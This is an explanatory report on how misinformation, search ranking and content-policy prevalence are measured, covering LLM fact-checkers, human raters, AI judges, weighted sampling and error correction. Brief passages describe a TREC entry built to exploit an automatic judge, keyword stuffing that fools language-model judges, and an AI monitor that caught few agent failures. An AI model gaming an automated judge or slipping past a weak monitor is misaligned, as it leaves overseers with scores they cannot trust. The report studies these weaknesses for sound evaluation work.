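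The direction of a model's errors also matters. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a squared error of only 0.05 on false claims but 1.21 on acceptable ones, so it erred heavily towards rejecting true claims. Search narrowed the gap, to 0.13 and 0.64. Claude Opus 4.6 with search was nearly even, at 0.20 and 0.16. A bias towards "false" does limited damage in a test where half the claims are false, but it could swamp a platform with wrongful flags. If a checker caught 90% of the false posts in the million above and rejected 5% of the acceptable ones, its precision would be 8%. The real figure might be higher, because many ordinary posts make no checkable claim and should drop out at the first step.

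Web search doesn't always help a model judge claims. Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on six sets of claims, with and without search. Search raised its average accuracy from 56% to 65%, and its accuracy on AVeriTeC, a set of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, from 53% to 77%. On health claims, its accuracy fell from 61% to 56%. Some of the gains may have come from finding fact-checkers' published verdicts, because the researchers blocked fact-checkers' websites only in their own search tool, and GPT-5.4 used its provider's. The researchers' small trained model averaged 70% with those websites blocked, though it had trained on claims from three of the six sets.

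DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of about 6,100 claims on its six-point scale, and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Standard models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's, which hardly ever cited a source. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models only had to find the right summary and copy its rating. The result is good evidence that language models can apply existing fact-checks to matching posts, but weak evidence that they can check a new claim.

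New claims are harder for models to check. In the *VeriTaS* tests, the average squared error of models without search rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8 for claims made after their training data ended. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that even a test made up of recent claims can be too easy, because some of them depend on old facts.

Chatbots do well on news that journalists have already reported. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered 88.1% of 12,600 questions about emerging news correctly, and the top four exceeded 90%. But a rumour about a polling station may spread before a chatbot can find any report about it.

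### Disagreement over the labels

All of these scores rely on treating somebody's verdict as correct. If professional fact-checkers agree with one another only about 60% of the time, a system can't match all of their verdicts, and its score partly depends on whose verdict the auditor uses.

Much of the disagreement may be about claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Wack and Warren had two people classify the verdict in each of 100 Grok replies as true, false, mixed or declined to answer. The two agreed on 84% of the replies, but on 99% of those that both had marked as either true or false. They were interpreting replies, which is easier than establishing facts. An auditor could report results separately for claims with unanimous reference labels, to show whether a system fails on clear falsehoods or only on borderline cases.

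In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) studied more subjective labels. They collected 97,696 X posts about the 2024 US election and had six language models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Meta, mark every post for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, none of which means that a post is false. For comparison, 34 American crowd workers labelled a random sample of 1,000 posts, three workers per post, and the researchers treated the majority vote as correct.

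The models agreed with one another more than the people did. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For conspiracy, kappa averaged 0.75 between models and 0.43 between people, and for satire it averaged 0.53 and 0.16. People gave the same answer about satire on 92% of posts, but satire is so rare that two raters who almost always answer "no" will agree that often without labelling the same posts as satire.

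In one study, the combined votes of three models identified 85% of the posts that people had labelled speculation and 81% of those labelled conspiracy, but only 49% of those labelled satire. Platforms and researchers are still tempted to use models because they cost less. Labelling 1,000 posts cost between $0.05 and $9 with a model, compared with an estimated $130 for a single crowd worker. Consistent labels from the models don't prove that the labels are right, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

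The crowd workers' politics affected their labels, though usually not by much. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association with ideology was largest for speculation, at 0.27, and only 0.06 for conspiracy. Centrists and independents used the speculation label most. Conservatives used it somewhat less than others and marked more posts as hate speech.

These findings are weak evidence about Republicans in general, because only three of the 34 workers were Republicans. The statistical tests also treated about 3,000 labels as independent, but one person's labels tend to resemble each other, so the results are less certain than they look. Still, a platform that trains a flagging model on such labels could build its raters' political leanings into the model, and an auditor who recruited similar raters would probably not notice.

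### Who runs these systems and what a flag does

Platforms disclose little about their flagging models. YouTube told Knowable Magazine, whose article Gavi republished, that it combines detection systems with human reviewers. YouTube removed 11,337 videos under its misinformation policies in the last quarter of 2025, but that count does not show how many it missed or how many it removed by mistake. TikTok, Meta and X did not answer the magazine's questions.

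On X, users now start much of the checking. Grok's verdict appears as a reply under the post, usually within seconds, but Wack and Warren found that only 30% of its answers named or linked to a source. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches that a reader could not check.

Meta built the largest system that acts automatically on human fact-checks. From 2016 it paid organisations such as Reuters, AFP and PolitiFact to rate posts, and its software applied their ratings to copies of those posts. In Australia alone, Meta showed warnings on more than 9.2 million pieces of Facebook content in 2023, according to Daily Maverick's *Meta is abandoning fact checking* (2025).

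In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and stop lowering fact-checked posts in the feed. It also narrowed its automatic searches for violations to illegal and high-severity content, such as terrorism and fraud, and said it would rely more on user reports for the rest. The American programme closed in April 2025. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, which users write and which appear only if people who usually disagree find them helpful. Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday* reports that Kaplan said the notes would carry no penalties, so an American post doesn't lose reach because it has a note.

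Zuckerberg's complaint about mistakes applies most directly to automated filters, which judge huge numbers of posts without human review, whereas the fact-checkers rated claims individually. Better matching might have reduced wrongful labels on copies without ending the fact-checks, but it would not have addressed his objection that the programme amounted to censorship.

Outside the United States the old penalties still apply, but they may not last. In September 2026 Meta began recruiting note writers in 16 Latin American countries. The notes are not yet visible there and the fact-checking programme continues for now, according to GeekWeek's *Nowy plan Mety wywołał oburzenie ekspertów. Użytkownicy ocenią, co jest prawdą*. Meta says that once it is confident the notes work, it will consider publishing them and phasing out the fact-checkers. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America.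 Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) describes the fact-checkers' alarm. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has urged it to keep both systems, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). If Meta follows the American model instead, a false post in Mexico or Chile could get a note, but a fact-checker's rating would no longer lower it in the feed.

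## Grading search results with human raters and AI judges

Auditors have to judge a search engine on how it orders a whole list of results, whereas they can check a flagging system one post at a time. Search companies usually hire people to grade individual results, then combine the grades into a score for the list.

Google has about 16,000 of these raters worldwide, Pandu Nayak testified in the antitrust trial in October 2023. They study 160 pages of guidelines, which Google publishes, and take a test on them. They grade how well each result matches a query and how reliable its source is. Google turns the grades into an "information satisfaction" (IS) score from 0 to 100. To illustrate the scale, Nayak said that deleting Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point.

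Engineers use IS to test changes. A set of test queries might contain 15,000 real searches whose results already have grades. A new version of the ranking system mostly reorders the same pages, so raters only have to grade the few pages that are new to the list. According to a chart shown at the trial, engineers ran 616,386 of these experiments. For a smaller number of changes, raters compare the old and new results side by side.

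Google also runs live experiments on what users click, but Nayak said small improvements in page quality tend to make the experiment results look slightly worse, because some users miss the clickbait.

### From grades to a score

Researchers commonly combine grades with a formula called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Suppose raters grade each page from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). The formula first turns each grade into a gain of 2^grade − 1, so that grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 1, 3 and 7. It then divides each gain by a discount that grows further down the list, because people pay less attention there:

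DCG = Σ (2^grade − 1) / log₂(position + 1)

NDCG is this total divided by the total for the best possible order. The invented list below, for the query "can dogs eat grapes", is graded only for relevance.

| Position | Page | Grade | Gain | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Grapes are a healthy treat for dogs" | 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | "How to prune a grapevine" | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |
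| 3 | "Ten foods dogs should avoid" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The total is 8.5. Swapping the last two pages would give the best order, with a total of 7 + 3/1.585, or about 8.89. The NDCG is therefore 8.5/8.89, or about 0.96.

That is a very good score, even though following the top result's advice could poison a dog. The rater graded the page correctly, because it is about exactly what the user asked. If raters also checked accuracy, and the auditor gave false pages a gain of zero, the same list would score 1.5 against an ideal of 3, or 0.5.

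Google's instructions on reliable sources partly address this, and the company tracks a separate page quality score. But a reliable source can still publish a false or outdated claim, so a high grade for the source doesn't establish that a particular claim is correct.

The score also depends on which pages count towards the ideal. If the auditor uses only the pages on the list, an engine that failed to retrieve the best page on the web can still score a perfect 1. The choice of discount affects the score too. According to *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), slides by an expert who testified against Google's own expert, Google's score for the top five positions weights them 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. The first result gets about 44% of the total weight, compared with 34% under the NDCG discount, so a false page in first place would matter more under Google's weights if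 the raters had marked it down.

### When the yardstick is also the training data

Google trains its ranking systems on the same kind of rater grades that it uses to measure them, a practice Oard put under the heading "Teaching to the Test". Google trains RankBrain, which reorders the top 20 or 30 results, on clicks and queries, then fine-tunes it on rater grades. It also fine-tunes DeepRank on rater grades, and trains RankEmbed on both click logs and rater grades. Mehta found that Google also uses the RankEmbed grades to measure the quality of its ordinary results. The signals that engineers design by hand depend partly on raters too. Google fits most of these signals to data such as page content, clicks and rater labels, according to notes of a call with a Google engineer, published by the U.S. Department of Justice.

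Training a ranking system on raters' grades makes its score weaker evidence that its results are useful. A grade reflects how useful a page is, but also the rater's mistakes. A system that has never learned from raters has no particular reason to share those mistakes, so a higher score usually means better results. Training on grades rewards the system for whatever raises them, including the mistakes. Engineers can test on new queries to check that a model hasn't just memorised old grades. This doesn't remove mistakes that raters make consistently, because the people grading the new queries follow the same guidelines and tend to go wrong in the same ways.

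Google knows about some of these mistakes. In internal documents quoted by Oard, it warns that raters may not understand technical queries and often undervalue fresh pages for queries that need them. Suppose raters prefer a council's permanent page about a polling station to this morning's notice that it has closed. A model trained on their grades may rank the permanent page first, which will raise its IS score even though the result is worse. Google has other signals that could correct this, including one that reflects user behaviour within about ten minutes.

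The problem also affects comparisons between companies. Google's expert, Edward Fox, measured a gap of about 3.9 IS points between Google and Bing, nearly eight times the value of Wikipedia on Nayak's scale. Oard argued that the true gap was smaller, partly because Google trains on IS grades and Bing does not. His argument is sound, but he did not quantify the effect in his public slides. He also noted that the raters had seen only mobile pages, while an internal Google document from 2020 described the two search engines as comparable on desktop.

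IS still tracks something besides raters' opinions, so training on grades has not made it meaningless. Google ran experiments that changed the quality of results, in one case lowering IS by a full point, and found that people searched more when IS was higher. But the experiments measured how much people used the search engine, and neither heavy use nor a click shows that an answer was true.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The plaintiffs in the antitrust case conceded that Google would not have to share its rater scores, so even the competitors that receive its click data won't get them.

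### Language models as graders

Microsoft's Bing has used language models to grade results, alongside expert human labellers, since late 2022. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) summarises the early results. The Bing team collected people's feedback on their own searches and chose the prompt that produced the grades closest to that feedback. They found that the model could do substantially better than outside human judges, who had to guess what the searcher had wanted. Bing kept checking the model's labels against those of trained assessors.

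Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini models grade passages from 0 to 3 for 97 queries from TREC, a long-running series of public search evaluations. TREC's human assessors had already graded the same passages. Cohen's kappa between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the assessors was only about 0.2, but it rose to 0.46 on the 2019 queries and 0.36 on the 2020 queries when the researchers reduced the grades to "relevant" or "not relevant". The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with people about as well or better, while the smallest model, Nano, did no better than chance. These models are now old, and current ones may agree with people more. Earlier work that the paper cites found that the largest models agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another.

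An AI judge with low agreement on individual grades may still help engineers choose between ranking systems. Gemini was lenient, often marking irrelevant passages as partly relevant. A judge that was equally lenient with every system could have a low kappa and still put the systems in the right order.

### Do AI judges favour AI rankers?

The more serious objection is that an AI judge may grade some rankers more leniently than others. Ranking and judging are almost the same task, since both estimate how relevant a page is to a query. If the ranker and the judge are similar models trained on similar text, they may make the same mistakes. For example, the ranker might put the false grape page first because it answers the question directly, and the judge might give it a 3 for the same reason, so the mistake would raise the ranker's score. *Judging the Judges* (2025) calls this circular evaluation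 and describes the extreme case, in which one model does both jobs. A company can make the evaluation more circular by training its ranker on the judge's labels.

Balog and colleagues tested the objection by adding six artificial rankings to seven AI rankers and a keyword baseline. They built one of the six by sorting the retrieved passages by their human grades, and made the other five by swapping good passages with bad ones. On the 2019 queries, the NDCG scores for the top ten results included these:

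| Ranking | Scored with human grades | Scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword baseline (BM25) | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Best AI ranker (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The sorted ranking scored well above the best AI ranker on human grades but below it on Gemini's. The 14 rankings make 91 pairs, and the published scores show that Gemini agreed with the human grades about which ranking was better in 49 of them, little better than chance. In 37 of the 42 disagreements, an artificial ranking scored higher on human grades and an AI ranker scored higher on Gemini's. Among the six artificial rankings alone, Gemini agreed with the human grades on 12 of 15 pairs. So Gemini could often tell better rankings from worse ones, but it gave AI rankers a large advantage.

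This test is also circular, which makes it less decisive than it looks. The researchers scored the sorted ranking with the same human grades they had used to build it. A second human panel would have disagreed with some of those grades and probably scored the ranking below 0.892. The reversal shows that Gemini's relevance judgments are closer to the AI rankers' than to the human assessors', but it doesn't show which are closer to what searchers want.

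Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the ranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash significantly higher than one built on another model, FLAN-UL2, in both years, although human grades showed no significant difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro also missed a difference between two other AI rankers that was clear in the human grades.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern after turning ranking models into judges. Each judge rated its own ranker highest, then rankers from the same family, then the rest. Some self-preference is almost inevitable when the same model ranks and grades. The preference for the same family matters more in practice, because a company might switch to another model in that family and believe it had an independent judge.

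Defenders of AI judges reply that human grades are not a gold standard, as Bing's comparison with outside judges suggests, and that AI judges get the overall order of systems right. At TREC in 2024, organisers found that fully automatic grading and human grading ranked the competing systems similarly. Having people edit the model's labels brought no obvious benefit.

That is real evidence, but ranking competition entries is easier for an AI judge than making the comparisons engineers need. A competition includes dozens of systems, some much worse than others, so a judge can match the human order quite well just by separating the strong from the weak. Balog and colleagues note that engineers often have to choose between a few strong systems or two versions of the same one. They also describe a TREC entry that came 5th under automatic grading and 28th under human grading. Its creators had designed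 it to exploit the automatic judge.

Defenders of AI judges have a stronger case against the claim that these judges prefer AI-written text. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in a sample of 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the new versions higher. When they replaced the passages in the sorted ranking with rewrites, the ranking's score barely changed. In this study, the bias towards AI rankers came from which passages the rankers chose, not from who had written them. Other studies have found a preference for AI-written text, so it may depend on the models and the task.

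AI judges are useful for spotting a clearly bad ranking system, but relying on them alone to show that one strong AI ranker beats another is risky. A judge from a different model family than the ranker should share fewer of its mistakes, but will probably still share some. Checking the judge against human grades on a small sample is a better safeguard.

None of these tests measured whether the pages were true. Auditors could ask for a separate accuracy grade, and a judge with web search, like the fact-checking models described earlier, would be better able to give one than a rater with only a few minutes. But a judge that searches with the engine it is auditing could find the same false pages and count them as confirmation.

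### What ordinary users notice

Raters and AI judges normally grade one page at a time, so they can miss problems that appear only in the list as a whole. Rezk and colleagues' three workshops at the University of Glasgow in late 2025 show this. Participants searched a copy of Wikipedia for "famous doctor". Based on relevance grades supplied by one of the researchers, the keyword system had an NDCG of 0.09 and the neural system had an NDCG of 1, the maximum.

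But participants noticed who was in the neural results. "All dead? All men?" one group wrote, adding that most of the doctors were European. Each page answered the query well, so grading pages one at a time would not have revealed the problem. An auditor who learns of it from such comments can then measure, for example, the share of women in the top ten results for many professions to find out whether "famous doctor" was an exception.

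The participants also traced problems to their causes. Many asked where the articles came from and how the system ranked them. When the researchers gave them filters and an automatic fairness setting, one participant compared using them to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". This was a good diagnosis because the neural system only reordered 100 pages that the keyword system had already found.

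The researchers used a crude manipulation, adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and snippet of an unrelated biography, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five for "Tylenol". Participants questioned the result only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look closely. A trained rater grading that page on its own would probably have marked it irrelevant immediately.

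Earlier work cited by Balog and colleagues found that randomly inserting the query's words into an irrelevant passage could fool most language models into marking it as relevant. The same trick can therefore work on both a neural ranker and an AI judge, though none of these studies tested it on both at once.

The researchers chose the queries, so participants had little chance to use their own knowledge. People who search for their own illness or town might notice errors that a rater or campus volunteer would miss.

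## Estimating from a sample how much misinformation people see

Prevalence directly measures how much misinformation a platform's users see. It is the share of all views that go to content that breaks a particular policy. A platform may not know this share even if it carefully evaluates its ranking and flagging systems.

Facebook (2019) listed four reasons why people see violating content: the platform finds it only after they have seen it, takes time to review it, reviews it and makes a mistake, or never finds it. Prevalence counts the views from all four, so removing a false post after most of its audience has seen it lowers prevalence only slightly.

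### Why reports and removals are poor substitutes

User reports are easy to count, but they depend on who chooses to report. Someone who believes that grapes are healthy for dogs has no reason to report a post that recommends them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system used at the image-sharing platform Pinterest and adds that some users don't report violating content because they went looking for it. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with the user reports that the company had confirmed.

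The number of posts a platform removes is just as hard to interpret. It can double because the platform got better at finding violations or because people posted twice as many. It also leaves out the violations the platform missed. Of the hate speech Facebook was removing in 2021, its software found over 97% before any user reported it, but Facebook (2021) conceded that this "proactive rate" doesn't show what the company is missing. A platform that removed 100 violating posts and left 900 up could report the same 97%.

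### Sampling the risky views more heavily

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to have people check a random sample of views, but violations are rare. Meta estimated that violent and graphic content, one of the more common violations, accounted for 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 views would contain about two of this kind.

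Many violations are much rarer. Torabi and Nimar S. (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe a system for rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. At these rates, reviewers may find no violations for days. If a random sample of 10,000 views contains no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. The system therefore reports an upper limit on the rate, as Meta does for its rarest violations.

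An auditor can estimate more precisely with the same number of checks by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. Suppose a platform's software marks some posts as risky, and those posts receive 5% of all views. The auditor checks 500 views of risky posts and 500 views of other posts.

| | Share of all views | Views checked | Violating | Violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5% | 500 | 100 | 20% |
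| Other | 95% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 101 | 10.1% |

The raw rate of 10.1% is far too high, because half the sample came from the riskiest twentieth of views. To undo this, the auditor weights each group by its real share of views:

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 1.00% + 0.19% = 1.19%

Another way to get the same answer is to count each violating view as one divided by its chance of selection. If the platform had 100 million views, 5 million of them risky, and the auditor checked one in 10,000 of the risky views, each violation found there stands for 10,000 views, so the 100 violations stand for a million. The auditor checked only one in 190,000 of the other views, so the single violation found there stands for 190,000. The total is 1.19 million violating views out of 100 million.

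The 95% interval is about 0.4 percentage points either way. A plain random sample of 1,000 views would have given about 0.7 points, and it would have taken roughly 2,700 views to match the weighted design. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that one violation among the other views. Had the auditor found two, the estimate would have been 1.38%. (With so few violations in a group, the usual formula for the interval is itself only rough.)

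The auditor needed to check views that the software hadn't marked as risky, even though 499 of these 500 checks found nothing. Without these checks, the auditor would have put prevalence at 1.00% and missed about a sixth of the violating views. The risk marking doesn't have to be accurate, but the method needs a probability sample, in which every view has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

Meta uses a version of this for certain violations. If people see a given violation more often in Groups than in the main feed, for example, it samples views in Groups at a higher rate.

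### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest replaces the two groups with a continuous scale. Its safety models give each item a risk score, and the measurement system multiplies that score by the item's views that day to get a sampling weight. An item with twice the views or twice the score is about twice as likely to enter the sample. The system adds a tiny constant to every score so that no item has a zero chance, and it assigns a typical score, such as the day's median, to new items that don't have one.

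Pinterest then estimates prevalence with a ratio. For each sampled item, it divides the item's views by the item's chance of selection. It adds up the results for the violating items and divides by the total for all sampled items:

Estimated prevalence = Σ (views × label ÷ chance) / Σ (views ÷ chance)

The label is 1 for an item that violates the policy and 0 otherwise. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views times its risk score, so the views cancel out and each sampled item is weighted by the inverse of its score. Suppose a sample has four items with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and only the first violates the policy. Their weights are 1.25, 2, 10 and 20, which add up to 33.25. The estimate is 1.25/33.25, or 3.8%, although a quarter of the sampled items violate the policy.

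Pinterest stores how each sampled item's views divide among countries, parts of the app and other categories. It can therefore use the same sample to estimate prevalence for search or for one country, though with wider confidence intervals.

Over a year of daily runs, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. For example, if 0.100% of views violated a policy, the system would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to between 0.105% and 0.1065%. The formula for these figures assumes that each day's error is independent of the previous day's, so Dobi and colleagues treat its results as a best case and check them against past data.

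A risk model can become less accurate as people find new ways to break the rules. Dobi and colleagues simulated this with 300,000 artificial items and repeated samples of 10,000. When they severely degraded the risk scores, the interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate differed from the true value by only 0.2%. This is expected, because a violating item with a wrongly low score rarely enters the sample but gets a large weight when it does. The estimates therefore vary more from sample to sample, but they aren't systematically too high or too low.

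The same property makes it risky to rely heavily on the scores. When the researchers raised each score to the fourth power before sampling, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but a handful of low-scoring items dominated each estimate. This made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with plain scores.

All of these simulations used correct labels, but in production the labels come from a language model that can process images. The model receives the item, its title and other details, and a description of the policy that experts have reviewed, and it returns a label with a short reason. Pinterest says this costs less than a tenth as much as human review and takes about a fifteenth of the time.

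Pinterest checks the model against a Golden Set of expert-labelled items, described in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026). The set deliberately differs from ordinary traffic by over-representing rare content and borderline cases, and software searches for new candidates unlike any already in it. Pinterest tests the labelling model on the newest items to see whether it handles new kinds of content. It also reruns the model on an old, fixed version of the set. If that score changes, the cause must be technical, since neither the items nor the model should have changed.

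The tests matter because models differ a lot. On the Golden Set for adult content, Gemini 2.5 Pro with one prompt had recall 22.5 percentage points higher than a single non-expert reviewer's, but its false positive rate was also 47.7 points higher. Later setups did better. In one policy area, a majority vote of three model calls had a false positive rate 2.7 points lower than a single reviewer's, though its recall was also 5 points lower.

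It is uncertain how much of this applies to misinformation. The system measures policy violations in general, and Dobi and colleagues identify the three policy areas behind their production figures only as A, B and C. A model can usually recognise nudity from the picture, but it often needs outside evidence to recognise a false claim, and most of the fact-checking models described earlier did markedly worse without web search. Pinterest also keeps absolute prevalence confidential for sensitive policies, so outsiders know how small a change the system can detect but not how much violating content users see.

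### How small labelling errors become large ones

Weighting corrects for how the auditor chose the sample. It does nothing about wrong labels, whether they come from a model or a person.

A labeller marks two kinds of views as violating: truly violating views that it catches, and acceptable views that it gets wrong. The first group is its recall times the true rate. The second is its false positive rate times the share of views that are acceptable. So:

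Measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If 1,000 of a million views are violating, the true rate is 0.1%. A labeller with 90% recall catches 900 of the violating views. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also marks 999 of the 999,000 acceptable views as violating. It therefore marks 1,899 views, more than half of them wrongly, and the estimated rate is 0.19%, which is 90% too high.

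A labeller that wrongly flags one acceptable view in a thousand would be excellent for measuring a common violation, but less so for a rare one. The table shows the same labeller at other true violation rates.

| True rate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.109% | About 11 times too high |
| 0.1% | 0.190% | 90% too high |
| 1% | 0.999% | Almost none |
| 10% | 9.09% | 9% too low |

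At a true rate of about 1%, the missed violations and the false positives cancel out. Below that, the false positives outnumber the missed violations. Low recall distorts the estimate much less. If the labeller caught only half of the violations at a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate would be 50% too high instead of 90%, so missing more violations would make the estimate more accurate. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

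False positives also make percentage changes in the rate look smaller, which matters even to people who only need the trend. If the true rate fell by half, from 0.1% to 0.05%, this labeller's estimate would fall by only 24%, from 0.190% to 0.145%.

A change in labelling can also look like a trend, as when better reviewer training raised Meta's estimate for nudity on Instagram. Meta more recently reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credited language models that had closed gaps in its enforcement. But in March it had said that its next reports would also reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. If the AI labelled fewer of the same pictures as violations than the earlier reviewers would have, part of the fall may come from the change in measurement.

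### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the auditor knows the labeller's error rates, the formula can run backwards:

True rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which gives back 0.1%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which was published in 1978 for disease screening.

Error rates are hard to know precisely, as an example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and was negative for 96.9% of uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates cuts the estimate to 2.4%. But the 96.9% figure was based on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had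 tested positive. Including the uncertainty in the error rates gives a 95% interval from below zero to almost 10%.

The problem is worse for rare violations. An auditor who has experts check 1,000 acceptable views can expect to find one false positive from the labeller above, and has a 37% chance of finding none. In that case the auditor would take the false positive rate to be zero, and the correction would move the estimate from 0.19% to 0.21%, further from the truth. If the auditor found two, the corrected estimate would be slightly negative. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 checks of acceptable views, and the AI labeller was supposed to avoid the expense of that much checking.

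Negative estimates are common enough that *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists them as one of the method's two main problems. Setting them to zero removes the low errors but keeps the high ones. In the simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), the corrected estimate was too high on average when 5% or fewer of the people were positive and the test wrongly flagged at least 5% of the rest. Nearly all of that bias came from setting negative values to zero.

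The correction is also unreliable when the labeller is weak. If recall equals the false positive rate, the labeller flags violating and acceptable views equally often, so the labels carry no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero. Even with a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%, the formula divides by 0.3, which more than triples any sampling error in the measured rate.

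Reweighting cannot recover the true rate when a labeller flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and it flagged nothing in the study's main batch. An auditor therefore learns very little from a near-zero rate when the labeller has low recall.

Finally, the error rates have to be measured on the same kind of content as the sample. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The formula divides by recall minus the false positive rate, which was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimate indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was the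 more accurate one. A platform would risk a similar error if it applied its labeller's error rates on English posts to Slovak ones, or last year's error rates to this year's rumours.

A test set like Pinterest's Golden Set is the wrong place to get error rates for the formula, because it is full of borderline cases, on which a labeller produces far more false positives than on ordinary posts. Pinterest instead sends part of each daily sample to human reviewers and weights their findings in the same way as the main estimate. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure on internal dashboards and applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. When a figure jumps, staff first relabel the same items and send those that most affect the estimate to experts, because a sudden rise in a rare violation may well be labelling error.

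Fiedler found that another method, prediction-powered inference, holds up better when the labeller is weak. It also needs human checks.

### Who sees it, and who decides what counts

Prevalence is an average over views, so it doesn't measure how violating views are distributed among users. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) notes this limit for illegal content. Suppose 1,000 users view 1,000 posts each, and 0.1% of those million views are of false claims. Each user might have seen one false claim, or ten users might have seen 100 each, a tenth of everything in their feeds, while the rest saw none. Prevalence is the same in both cases, but the second could be much worse, because people who repeatedly see the same false claim may come to believe it.

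Dobi and colleagues also suggest measuring "user reach", the share of a day's users who saw at least one violating item. This would distinguish the two cases in the example, at 100% for the first and 1% for the second, but on its own it would make the second look a hundred times better. An auditor would also want to know how many violating views the most exposed users had, which requires logs that connect views to users. Pinterest's samples deliberately contain no user identities, and Dobi and colleagues leave user reach to future work.

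Some views are also more harmful than others. Meta's metric is based on the assumption that harm is proportional to views, so a false cure for cancer counts the same as a false rumour about a footballer if both get the same number of views. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) gives child safety as an example of a problem too severe and too rare for prevalence to measure. Meta's metric also excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, where people may pass on rumours that no reviewer will sample.

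Measured prevalence also depends on the policy. If a platform stops treating a certain claim as a violation, prevalence falls the same day, even though everyone's feed is unchanged. Labeling the same posts under both versions of the rules is a good safeguard. Pinterest's experts do this with the Golden Set after a policy change, which shows how many items changed category because of the wording alone. Readers of a published prevalence figure would need the same comparison to know whether a fall meant that people saw less misinformation. For contested subjects, they would also need to know who decided what was false.

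### What outsiders can estimate without view logs

A platform has data on how often people viewed each post, but outsiders usually have to find posts by searching, which limits what they can conclude.

The largest attempt so far is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), which covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The researchers used about 100 keywords per language to collect 3.3 million posts from October 2025 about health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics. They then drew about 500 posts per platform and country, which professional fact-checkers labeled. A post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000.

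| Platform | False or misleading | Including borderline and abusive posts |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 4.1% |

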